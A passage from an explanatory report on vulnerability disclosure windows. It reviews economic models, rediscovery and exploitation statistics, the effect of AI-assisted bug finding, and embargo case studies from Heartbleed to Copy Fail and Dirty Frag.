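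A law that forces companies to announce every flaw would therefore do harm in some cases, and Choi and colleagues concluded that it does not necessarily improve welfare. Their result is a reason for caution about mandatory disclosure, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to the company, whose interests can differ from its customers'.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar condition using a game between vendors, users and a hacker. In this game, disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when it costs the hacker little to search for a *zero-day*, a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about or has not fixed. If searching is expensive, the update reveals a flaw that the hacker would have had difficulty finding. Both models point towards more disclosure if AI has made flaws much cheaper to find, as Project Zero and Anthropic now argue.

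The person who finds a flaw may also be an ordinary user with something to lose. In *To Disclose or Not?*, Nizovtsev and Thursby used game theory to show that full public disclosure can be an *equilibrium* among users who only want to minimise their own losses, meaning that no user would gain by acting differently while the others carried on as before. Full disclosure can therefore be explained without the vanity or recklessness that critics of the full-disclosure movement sometimes blame for it. An equilibrium can still be bad for society, so Nizovtsev and Thursby separately worked out when full disclosure is socially desirable.

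### Telling skill from luck

All of these models are meant to help choose a disclosure policy. In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, Householder and Spring (2022) instead sought a way to judge from past cases whether coordinated disclosure was working, and noted that few measures of this existed. A good outcome in one case proves little, because attackers may not have noticed the flaw.

They described each case by the order of six events:

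- **V:** the vendor becomes aware of the flaw.
- **F:** a fix is ready.
- **D:** the fix is deployed on users' machines.
- **P:** the public becomes aware of the flaw.
- **X:** an exploit becomes public.
- **A:** attacks occur.

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* defines a *history* as a sequence containing each of six events exactly once. The events can occur in 720 orders, but most make no sense. The vendor must know about the flaw before it can fix it, and the fix must exist before anyone can deploy it. If the public learns of the flaw first, the model assumes that the vendor hears of it next, and a public exploit likewise makes the public aware. These rules leave 70 possible histories.

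CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* ranks the possible histories of a flaw from worst to best. It rates a history as bad if attacks come before the vendor is aware of the flaw, and as very good if users have the fix before an exploit becomes public or attacks begin. The ranking is only a partial order, because many pairs have no clear winner and each history may be better in a different respect.

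To separate skill from luck, Householder and Spring calculated how often each desirable order of events would occur by chance. Their baseline treats every event that could happen next as equally likely. At the start of a case, four events are possible: the vendor learns of the flaw (V), the public learns of it (P), an exploit is published (X), or attacks begin (A). The vendor learns of the flaw before attacks begin if V, P or X comes first, because P or X would inform it immediately. By chance, this happens in three cases out of four.

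Getting a fix onto users' machines before the public knows about the flaw is much harder. The vendor must learn of the flaw (V) before the public does (P) or an exploit is published (X), which has a one in three chance. The fix must then be ready (F) before P or X, and then deployed (D) before either, each with the same one in three chance. Attacks don't affect this ordering, so the calculation omits them. The chance of all three steps is 1/27, or about 3.7%, which matches CERT/CC's figure of 0.037.

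The skill score is the observed frequency minus the chance frequency, divided by one minus the chance frequency. A score of 0 means the record matches chance, a score of 1 means the good ordering happened every time, and a negative score means the record is worse than chance. The table shows these scores for an imaginary coordinator who achieves each ordering in 80% of cases.

| Ordering | Frequency by chance | Skill score at 80% |
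|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware before attacks | 75% | 0.20 |
| Fix deployed before attacks | 19% | 0.75 |
| Fix deployed before the public is aware | 3.7% | 0.79 |

The same 80% success rate is barely better than luck in the first row but a considerable achievement in the other two. Householder and Spring found evidence of significant skill when they applied the measure to several existing datasets.

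The baseline is the weakest part of the method because the six events have no real-world reason to be equally likely. A coordinator can get a high score for very little work if attackers would almost never have found the flaw. Undetected attacks are also missing from the records, which makes everyone's results look better than they are. The model keeps only the order of events, so a fix that arrives a day before the first attack counts the same as one that arrives a year before it, and the score can't show whether a 90-day window was too long. It can still show when a coordinator claims success for outcomes that chance would usually have produced.

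### An illustration: when to stop waiting

A small model shows how a number of days could come out of assumptions like these. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Someone has reported a flaw privately, there is no fix yet, and the finder has to choose a day on which to publish regardless. Four quantities matter:

- *r* is the rate per day at which attackers find the flaw. The chance that they have found it by day *t* is 1 − e^(−rt).
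- *h* is the hidden harm per day once they have found it.
- *m* is the chance per day that a fix arrives. If m = 1/60, a fix takes 60 days on average.
- *H* is the one-off cost of publishing without a fix, which covers all the attacks that follow from publication.

A fix or a publication ends the hidden harm. Each extra day of waiting brings a chance *m* of avoiding the cost *H*, so it saves mH on average. It also costs h(1 − e^(−rt)), the hidden harm multiplied by the chance that attackers already have the flaw. That cost starts at zero and rises every day, while the saving stays the same. The finder should wait until the two are equal and then publish, which happens on day

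T = −ln(1 − mH/h) / r

Suppose a fix takes 60 days on average and publishing without one does as much damage as 30 days of hidden attacks, so that m = 1/60 and H = 30h. Then mH/h is one half, and the finder should publish on the day when the probability that attackers have the flaw reaches one half. That is day 90 if r = 0.0077 and day 30 if r = 0.0231, so tripling the rate of rediscovery cuts the window to a third. Project Zero plans to make a cut of the same size by 2028, but the match results from the numbers chosen here, and Project Zero did not publish any such calculation.

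The harm expected under each policy shows how much a wrong choice would matter. The figures below are in days' worth of hidden attacks.

| Policy | Slow rediscovery (r = 0.0077) | Fast rediscovery (r = 0.0231) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Publish on day 30 if there is no fix | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Publish on day 90 if there is no fix | 16.8 | 28.9 |
| Never publish before a fix | 19.0 | 34.9 |

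When rediscovery of a flaw is slow, even waiting indefinitely is only slightly worse than the best policy. But when it is fast, a 90-day window is hardly better than publishing immediately, and waiting indefinitely is worse than either. So an organisation that keeps its old deadline after rediscovery speeds up can lose nearly all the benefit of secrecy.

The recommended day also depends heavily on *H*, which is hard to estimate. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a comparison of real attacks, found that full disclosure makes attacks spread faster and reach more targets than limited disclosure does, so *H* is not negligible. If publication did as much damage as 45 days of hidden attacks instead of 30, the slow-rediscovery window would double from 90 days to 180. If it did only as much as 15 days, the window would shrink to 37 days. People who agree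 on how fast attackers rediscover flaws may therefore still want very different deadlines because they estimate *H* differently.

### Where the illustration breaks down

If *mH* is at least as large as *h*, the formula has no solution, and the finder should never publish before a fix. This can happen when publication is extremely damaging. With a 60-day average repair time, it happens once *H* equals the harm from 60 days of hidden attacks. Some hardware flaws may meet this condition, since repairs can be slow and users can do little to protect themselves in the meantime. Relying on this result is still dangerous, because anyone who wants to keep a flaw secret forever only has to claim that *H* is large.

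An imminent fix has the same effect. If the vendor is testing a patch and expects it in five days, *m* is about 1/5, and the benefit of waiting one more day is six times the greatest possible harm. This is essentially the argument for a grace period. If the vendor has refused to write a fix, *m* is zero and the finder should publish at once, as Project Zero does. The formula treats *m* as constant, though, and in practice the finder learns about it mostly from the vendor, who has a reason to sound optimistic.

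The more serious omission is that vendors respond to deadlines. Arora and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure speeds up patching, whereas the illustration fixes the vendor's speed in advance. Simply making *m* larger creates a new problem. If the deadline cuts the vendor's average repair time from 60 days to 40, the formula's window grows from 90 days to 180, because a fix is now more likely to be worth waiting for. A finder who recalculated would then extend the deadline, and a vendor who expected this would have no reason to hurry. The finder can avoid this problem by announcing the deadline beforehand and keeping to it, even when a few more weeks of secrecy would look better at the time. Project Zero's reluctance to grant extensions makes more sense as a commitment of this kind than as a judgement about each flaw.

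The formula also covers one flaw at a time, while maintainers face a queue. AI tools have made it possible for nearly anyone to find vulnerabilities, as Open Source Security (2026) observed. Suppose a team can fix one flaw every six days and has ten reports waiting, each equally likely to be next. If new reports keep the queue at that length, each flaw waits 60 days on average. With 20 reports, the average wait is 120 days, *m* halves, and the formula gives a publication deadline of 37 days for each flaw. The team would fix only about a quarter of the flaws by then, and finders would publish the rest without a fix.

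That might be the right decision for any single flaw, but the publications together would arrive faster than users could respond to them, so the harm from each would probably exceed *H*. Meeting one deadline would also delay other fixes, as vendors had warned Project Zero. A model of the queue would have to include decisions that the illustration leaves out, such as which flaws to fix first, how many a finder should report at once, and whether the finder should also write the patches.

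## Measurements and experiments on fixing, rediscovery and attack

A period of secrecy helps only if vendors use it to write a fix and attackers mostly fail to find the flaw in the meantime. Researchers have measured both, though seldom for the same flaws and mostly before AI systems could search code well. Fairly good evidence shows that publication makes vendors fix flaws faster. The evidence on rediscovery is much thinner, although Google and Anthropic now rely on it to justify shorter deadlines.

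### Whether publication hurries vendors

The main study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that catalogued vulnerabilities. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The 137% is an increase in the rate of patching, so a vendor with a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while the flaw was secret would have a chance of about 4.7% once the flaw was public. The 2010 version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, put the increase at nearly two and a half times.

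Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They thought this might reflect CERT/CC's closer contact with vendors and the value of its analysis. If so, vendors patch quickly partly because they know and trust the coordinator, and a finder who copies only the deadline will benefit less from it.

Nobody assigned these flaws to publication or secrecy at random, so the effect of disclosure is hard to isolate. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the group's data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw comparison, contrary to expectation, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than privately reported ones, probably because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors hurried to fix those.

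After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog's author concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a second model. That conclusion looks doubtful because this kind of model estimates how quickly patches arrive. A positive coefficient therefore means a faster patch, and the average coefficient for private reports was positive. The author also concedes that the model fits the data very poorly. The reanalysis therefore offers little support to either side, which leaves the original estimates, now more than 20 years old.

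Project Zero's record is more recent but is weaker evidence about cause. In January 2020 the team reported that vendors fixed 97.7% of its reports within its 90-day policy, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announce's Project Zero's Full 90-Day Disclosure Policy* (2020). That figure probably includes fixes made during the 14-day grace period, since vendors used those extra days to fix about 12% of the flaws reported between 2015 and 2025. It shows that vendors can nearly always meet a deadline of about three months. It doesn't show how many could meet a 30-day deadline. It also doesn't show how many would have been just as quick with no deadline, because Project Zero had no comparison group.

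GNOME has found that maintainers fix a flaw within about three weeks or not at all, which is more directly relevant to a 30-day window. *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (GNOME, 2026) also reports that once a flaw is public and has a CVE identifier, contributors who don't normally maintain the project sometimes try to fix it. Publication can therefore lead to a fix by bringing in someone new to write it, an effect that the economic models of deadlines leave out. This supports a shorter window at GNOME, though the only evidence is one coordinator's account.

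The GNOME findings may not hold for everything that runs software. RAND, a research organisation, found that the average interval between minor software updates ranged from 20 days for mobile phones to 178 days for industrial control systems. A control-system maker with a 30-day deadline would usually have to issue a special update, and its customers would have to install it outside their normal routine. A deadline that fits one industry's routine may therefore be far too short for another's, although these intervals don't measure how long a fix takes to write.

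### Rediscovery before AI

Most of the numbers people cite on rediscovery come from two 2017 studies. In one of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits that a private group (pseudonym BUSBY) had developed for flaws unknown to vendors. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would independently discover a given flaw was under 1% within 90 days and 5.7% within a year. Over the life of the dataset, 40% of the flaws became public. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

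In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied the rediscovery of flaws in popular software, including Google's Chrome browser and Android phone system. Their first version put the rate of rediscovery within a year at 15% to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Their October 2017 revision put the rate at 12.7% for the whole dataset.

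| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | Those behind a private group's exploits | Those in widely used software |
| Rediscovery rate | Under 1% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year | 12.7% overall: 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |
| Main weakness | Small and possibly unusual collection | Misses finders who never report |

The rates differ partly because the flaws differ. A group that develops exploits to use or sell has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, because it loses the exploit when someone else reports the flaw. Chrome and Android attract many researchers looking for rewards, who often search the same places with similar tools. Someone who finds an ordinary flaw in a popular browser should probably expect something closer to the higher rate.

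The chosen interval can also greatly change the measured rediscovery rate, as Herr and Ablon warned in their joint presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). The vulnerabilities in the BUSBY dataset could support a rate of under 1% if counted over 90 days, or 40% if counted over the dataset's lifetime. Anyone setting a disclosure window needs the rate over that window, and can't simply divide an annual rate by the number of days.

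Rediscovery seems to happen early. Herr and colleagues found that, for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of it took place in the first month after the original disclosure. That implies that other people found at least 6 in 100 Chrome flaws and 13 in 100 Android flaws within a month. It weakens the case for shortening a 90-day window to 30 days, because most rediscoveries would have happened before day 30. But the pattern may be partly an artefact of fast repairs, because once the maker fixes a flaw, nobody can find it again in the current version.

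Neither study could measure how many attackers found a flaw and kept quiet. These attackers are the main concern of disclosure policy, and there may be more or fewer of them than researchers who report duplicates.

The RAND study provides some evidence on Project Zero's dispute with Anthropic over severity. The Intercept (2017) reported that the study found severe flaws were no more likely than minor ones to be fixed quickly, and that exploits for more widely available programs did not have shorter lives. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter at least a decade, with no pattern to predict which. This is consistent with Project Zero's view that a severity rating doesn't show how soon someone else will find the flaw. The evidence is limited because a private group would be unlikely to write exploits for trivial flaws.

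All of these rates are lower than those in the illustration of when to stop waiting, where even the "slow" case assumed that attackers had a 50% chance of finding a flaw within 90 days. With the 2017 rates and the illustration's other inputs unchanged, the best window would be well over 90 days. Those other inputs were invented, so this result does not support longer windows. It does show how much higher the rates would have to be for advocates of a 30-day window to rely on rediscovery alone. In the illustration, 30 days was best when attackers found half of all flaws within a month.

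### Rediscovery since AI began searching

AI could plausibly cause an increase of that size. Several companies now run capable models over the same popular projects, and the models may find similar mistakes. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel developer, reported in the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that independent groups had found the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Reports like this led the kernel developers to treat AI-assisted findings as public from the start. They show that collisions happen, but not in what share of cases.

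Anthropic and Google both cited rising rediscovery when they shortened their deadlines, but neither gave a rate. Both are well placed to calculate one, because vendors normally tell people when a flaw they report is already known. They could publish the share of their reports that were duplicates and how long the vendor had known about each flaw.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides a rough substitute from outside Anthropic. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its models had found and counted 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 are among the 202 flaws that the ledger listed as fixed, they make up about 9% of that group.

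The true rate could be well above or below that. A flaw that already has a patch can appear in the ledger sooner than one still waiting for a fix, which would inflate the share. Some maintainers may also have removed a flaw by accident while rewriting the code, without anybody rediscovering it. But the count leaves out anyone who found one of these flaws and hadn't reported it. Garrity expects such overlaps to increase as unreported findings age. His figure mostly supports reporting to maintainers faster, since these flaws were waiting for Anthropic's reviewers and no disclosure window had started.

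Evidence from competing AI systems is mixed on how likely they are to rediscover each other's findings. Fort, of the AI security company AISLE, says that its system finds new flaws in code that Anthropic's Mythos model has already searched, including the FreeBSD operating system. If so, one system can find flaws that another has missed. But this doesn't show how many of Mythos's own findings AISLE's system would repeat, which is the number that matters for secrecy. AISLE has also argued that cheaper models can identify some of the same bugs as Mythos, which would mean that more parties could rediscover them. AISLE sells a rival product and benefits from both claims. A better test would be to run several systems separately on the same code and count the flaws they had in common.

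Using AI to handle a report might also spread the secret. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software project OpenStack, raised this possibility in a message that Walton (2026) quotes on the same mailing list. If AI services train their models on what users type, a maintainer who asks a model to help fix a secret flaw could make the flaw easier for later users to find. Stanley wondered whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk, and how long the lag would be. He offered no measurements, and the answers would depend on how each service treats its users' data.

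### How soon attacks begin

Figures on *time to exploit* measure the gap between some public event and the first known attack. VulnCheck counts from the day a flaw's CVE entry is published. The table gives figures from its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), converted to percentages, for flaws whose exploitation first became known in each period.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
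|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median gap fell from 120 days to 80. The table suggests that it fell largely because a smaller share of the newly exploited flaws were more than a year old. The share that attackers exploited within a month barely changed, from about 38% in 2025 to about 39% in the first half of 2026.

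The fall in same-day exploitation may only mean that 2025 was an unusual year, since the share was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). Garrity found about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, versus 196 and 194 in his comparisons for 2024 and 2025. The number of published CVEs had grown 45% in six months without a similar rise in early attacks so far, although evidence of exploitation often arrives late.

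Google's series looks much more alarming. Kutscher (2026) estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that the mean time to exploit, measured from the release of the patch, was minus seven days in 2025. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Averages of this kind depend heavily on a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months, so a negative mean doesn't imply that attackers usually strike before the patch. For example, if they exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would also be minus seven days.

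In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but down from 100 in 2023.

Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed serious flaws rose from 71 cases to 146 in a year, and that the median time before a flaw entered the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell. That median can also fall because officials add entries faster. The companies all draw on different sets of flaws and measure time from different events, so their numbers can't be combined into one trend. Those that sell security products also have a reason to stress urgency.

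None of these series separates attacks before a patch on flaws that a finder had privately reported and was waiting to publish from attacks on flaws that only the attackers knew about. Only the first kind counts against a long disclosure window, because in the second there was no window to shorten. A useful statistic would be the share of privately reported flaws that attackers began to exploit before the finder published. Organisations such as Project Zero could count these cases afterwards.

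Attacks that begin soon after a patch are relevant to soak time. The increase in the 1-to-31-day group supports the view that attackers quickly use what becomes public. That is a reason for users to install patches faster, but it doesn't settle whether finders should hold back technical details, because the figures don't show whether attackers worked from the patch or from a published explanation.

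AI is likely to make the patch alone more useful to attackers. The 30-minute exploit that The Decoder reported in May 2026 shows that exploit development can be fast, but not how often it succeeds or how much expert help it needs. Counts of published exploits are also inconclusive. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 identifiers, covering 16.5% more flaws than the previous year, but attributed much of that growth to AI-generated code, some of which didn't work or was misleading.

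So far, attackers have exploited flaws found with AI at about the same rate as flaws in general. Of the 1,061 published flaws that Garrity traced to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. He concludes that people have overhyped the danger relative to the evidence. This is fair for published flaws, most of which the finders had reported to defenders, but his data don't cover flaws that attackers find with AI and never report.

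### Whether warnings lead people to patch

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, became public in April 2014. About three weeks later, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues tested whether warning operators would lead more of them to install the fix. They scanned the internet for machines that were still vulnerable, randomly divided the operators into two groups, and emailed one group immediately and the other later. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), they report that by the time they emailed the second group, 39.5% of the first had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second. The warning therefore increased patching by 47% in relative terms.

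Heartbleed had been in the news around the world, so the people who received a personal warning in the experiment had already had every chance to hear of the flaw. Many still acted only when somebody told them their own machines were affected, so publishing an account of a flaw is evidently a poor substitute for telling the people at risk.

Frank Li and colleagues tested several kinds of warning in *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016). They contacted thousands of network operators about problems such as exposed industrial control systems, and kept a comparison group that received no message. Emailing the operators' listed contacts directly with full details worked better than going through national response teams. But most of the people contacted did nothing, many of the rest fixed only part of the problem, and repeating the message didn't help.

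These are the strongest designs in this field, but they tested operators who could already protect themselves, so they don't measure whether a deadline makes a vendor write a fix sooner. They are relevant to soak time, because a month of silence will not help operators who would ignore the patch for a year. Organisations fully deal with only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Tenable's (2026) summary of a report by the telecommunications company Verizon. Finders know little about how many users install an update during the soak time.

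Project Zero could have learned something similar from its own policy changes. Willis presented the early notices of 2025 as a trial and promised to monitor the effects and share the findings. But the team gave notice of every new report, so it had no control group. If phone makers now include chipmakers' fixes sooner, the cause may be the notices or something else. Project Zero could have delayed the notice for a random half of its reports and compared how long the fixes took to reach phones. That would have been fairly harmless, since no report had an early notice until 2025. Full X will have the same problem, because it moves every vendor to the shorter deadline on the same date.

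### Surveys and overload

Surveys can show why finders publish, which records of dates cannot. In 2016, a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) surveyed security researchers and found that 92% generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. Only 15% expected a payment, but 70% expected regular communication about the flaw, and 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. The respondents chose to take part, so they were probably more cooperative than researchers as a whole. The answers suggest that a vendor who wants more time may have more success sending regular updates than arguing over the number of days, much as RFPolicy had assumed in 2000.

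That survey is a decade old and predates the surge in AI-generated reports. More recent evidence from maintainers is mostly testimony. Stanley (2026) says OpenStack's processes are "bursting at the seams" even with a 90-day limit on embargoes. According to *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, several maintainers complain that AI-written reports are as long as blog posts, so checking whether the flaw is real takes longer than necessary.

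Complaints of this kind show that maintainers have too much to do, but not that secrets leak faster. On their own, they could justify a longer window as easily as a shorter one. An overloaded team needs more time to reach each report, but it may also be unable to ask for help while the flaw is secret, which is a reason to disclose sooner. Stanley was tempted to stop embargoing AI-found flaws altogether, citing both the volume of reports and the risk of early disclosure. The volume of reports would still be a reason even if rediscovery had not risen at all.

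Publication relieves an overloaded project only if someone comes forward to help, as sometimes happens at GNOME. Otherwise, more people see the same backlog. More staff can help more than either kind of deadline. LWN's *Firefox: The zero-days are numbered* reports that a single Mozilla release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Mozilla has paid engineers, but a volunteer project that received 271 valid reports would struggle to meet any deadline. A finder would probably help such a project more by sending fewer and shorter reports, each with a tested patch, than by changing the deadline.

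## Software embargoes that held, broke or ran late

The six cases listed here, among the best documented, show who heard about a flaw early, who did not, and what finally led someone to publish. Statistics on repair times and rediscovery leave out these details.

| Case | First private report | Planned publication | Actual publication | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 1 April 2014 | 9 April | 7 April 2014 | A second finder reported it |
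| Windows 8.1 flaw | 13 October 2014 | 11 January | 11 January 2015 | Project Zero's deadline |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 1 June 2017 | 9 January | 3 January 2018 | Press reports, after fixes became visible |
| KRACK | Mid-July 2017 | End of August, later 16 October | 16 October 2017 | The agreed date |
| Copy Fail | 23 March 2026 | No agreed date | 29 April 2026 | The finder published |
| Dirty Frag | 30 April 2026 | 12 May | 7 May 2026 | An outsider published an exploit |

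### Heartbleed: early warning for a few

The Heartbleed bug exposed passwords and encryption keys on servers that used OpenSSL. A Google researcher found it, and Google began protecting its own servers before telling OpenSSL's developers. Facebook also had some warning before the bug became public, as did Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for other companies. Amazon, Yahoo and Cisco had no warning, and Linux distributions had a few hours at best.

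On 7 April, OpenSSL learned through Finland's cybersecurity agency that a Finnish company, Codenomicon, had found the same flaw. OpenSSL released the fix that day instead of waiting until the 9th. Mark Cox of OpenSSL explained that two discoveries so close together made it riskier to leave the flaw unpatched. This was a sensible reason to end the embargo early, since a second discovery suggests that others may also have found the flaw.

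Losing two days of secrecy probably mattered less than the choice of whom to warn. The companies warned in advance were safe on the day of publication, while everyone else began patching as attackers read the same announcement. Within a week, the Canada Revenue Agency reported that someone had used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers. A wider warning might have leaked, though, and in the later notification experiment many operators patched only when somebody contacted them directly.

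### Two days before a Microsoft patch

The Windows flaw let someone with an ordinary account gain greater control of a computer. By Google's account, Microsoft first planned to fix it in February 2015, then moved the fix to January after hearing that Project Zero's 90-day deadline would not change. The deadline fell on Sunday, January 11, two days before Microsoft's January update was due. Microsoft asked Google to wait for the update, but Google published that Sunday.

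According to Tech Brew, Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment. It argued that customers plan around its monthly updates and that publishing two days early helped only attackers. Google maintained that Microsoft had had 90 days, the same deadline every vendor got.

Both companies had a point. The firm deadline seems to have brought the fix forward by a month, which protected users. But once Microsoft had set the release date, refusing to wait two more days could not speed up this fix. It could only persuade vendors that Google would be equally firm next time. The grace period that Project Zero adopted a month later would have allowed the delay without any bargaining.

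### Seven months for Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown were design flaws in processors that could let one program read another's secrets. Project Zero reported them to the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The chip companies could not protect users alone, so makers of operating systems and large cloud companies joined the embargo over the following months. Several academic groups found the flaws independently in the same period, long before AI tools could have explained the rediscovery.

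Linux developers had to work on their fix in public, and in the last months of 2017 outsiders could see them rushing through a large kernel change without a convincing explanation. On 26 December, an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why AMD's processors did not need the change, which revealed roughly where the problem lay. The Register reported the story on 2 January, and the companies published the next day.

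They published only six days early, but the stronger complaint was about whom they had left out. Smaller cloud providers and CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the news. CERT/CC had to write public advice in a hurry and at first told people to replace their processors. Intel told members of Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's cybersecurity team, before the press reports, because it had no sign that attackers were using the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government.

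Intel's reason justifies hiding the details from attackers, but not from the public's defenders. A company might reasonably hesitate to tell a government that also hacks other people's computers, but that worry applies to foreign governments too, and Intel had already taken that risk by telling companies in China. Hardware changes slowly, so a wait of several months was defensible, but it was much less defensible to leave the smaller cloud providers to start work on publication day.

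### KRACK and OpenBSD's early fix

KRACK was a weakness in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, so almost every maker of phones, computers and routers needed a fix. Mathy Vanhoef, the researcher who found it, told the developers of the OpenBSD operating system on 15 July 2017 and sent a suggested patch. OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, objected that holding back a finished patch for a month discourages volunteers. Vanhoef agreed that OpenBSD could fix the flaw quietly.

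Publication was then due around the end of August, but the date moved to 16 October after CERT/CC became involved and warned many more vendors. OpenBSD released its fix on 30 August, so anyone who studied the change had nearly seven weeks before publication to work out what it repaired.

No one is known to have done so, and OpenBSD had permission, but Vanhoef called that permission a mistake and said he would tell OpenBSD about future flaws closer to the end of the embargo. This is reasonable from his point of view, since one early fix can expose every other vendor's customers. But OpenBSD's users will now wait longer for protection because its developers worked quickly. The KRACK embargo held for three months, but at the pace of the slower vendors.

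### Copy Fail: the fix nobody noticed

The Copy Fail flaw let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. The security company Theori announced that the flaw had gone unnoticed for nine years and that its AI tool, Xint Code, had found it in an hour. According to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026), Theori reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, and the fix entered the main version of Linux on 1 April. Theori published its account and a working exploit on 29 April.

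The four weeks between fix and publication were almost the 30 days that Project Zero allowed at the time. The delay did little good here, because most people run a kernel supplied by a distribution, and many distributions had not yet included the fix. Fedora, which stays close to the latest kernel releases, already had the fix when the exploit came out, as a comment in Red Hat's *Bug 2460538 (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) points out. Stanescu's *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) describes a way to disable the affected component, which Ubuntu offered on 30 April. AlmaLinux began sending out patched kernels on 1 May, according to Wright's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) Patches Released* (2026). Red Hat's fix for version 9 of its main product arrived on 4 May.

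The distributions had received a limited warning on 25 April, when the volunteers who assign CVE identifiers to kernel flaws gave Copy Fail a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. But Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, counted 168 kernel flaws scored that day, with the others ranging from 7.1 to 9.8, and nothing in the entry suggested that an exploit was about to appear. Shepherd (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, complained that users could learn nothing about the threat from the entry's description, which was copied from the developers' note on the fix.

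Solar Designer, who runs the distributions' private list, asked the kernel team to warn that list about a week before a major flaw becomes public. Greg KH (2026) refused in *CVE-2026-31431*. He wrote that the kernel team may not notify anyone in advance, because it would then have to tell everyone about everything, and that this was the only arrangement legal and government agencies had agreed to. He advised distributions to ship the latest kernel release, which contains every known fix.

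How much the kernel team knew is unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH) argued that the team constantly receives reports of this type and that nothing set this one apart until Theori released its exploit. When Shepherd asked whether Theori had given the team the exploit or described its severity, Kroah-Hartman replied that he did not remember.

Theori could have warned the distributions itself, but it reportedly assumed that they had their own ways of learning about critical fixes. The kernel's instructions would not have encouraged a warning, since they tell anyone reporting a flaw not to contact the distributions list before fully understanding the obligations involved. Shepherd called the wording ominous, and Greg KH replied that this was intentional, because he thinks the list causes more problems than it is worth. In March, the security company Qualys had announced that it would stop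 telling the list about kernel flaws. It had found the distributions' testing useful but could no longer reconcile the kernel's rules with the list's. By July, a Qualys advisory about a kernel flaw was on the list again, according to Openwall.

*How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways* (Wilson, 2026) introduces a podcast in which two of Theori's leaders discuss what went wrong. Publication came too soon for users of the slower distributions, but waiting a few more weeks would have helped them little if nobody had told the distributions which fix to hurry. Privately warning the distributions on 22 April would probably have helped more than delaying publication to the end of May.

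### Dirty Frag: four hours on a private list

Copy Fail drew attention to similar mistakes elsewhere in the Linux kernel. According to The Record, independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two linked flaws, together called Dirty Frag, to Linux maintainers on 30 April. About nine hours after Kim reported one of them, another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported the same flaw.

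Kernel developers fixed that flaw in public without drawing attention to its importance, as they normally do. The change then had to go unnoticed until the distributions were ready. Kim told the distributions list at 15:01 UTC on 7 May and asked for a five-day embargo, but by then outsiders had understood the change. SiCk (2026) explained in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that another security developer had publicly likened the change to Copy Fail, and that SiCk then worked out an exploit from the fix and published it on 7 May.

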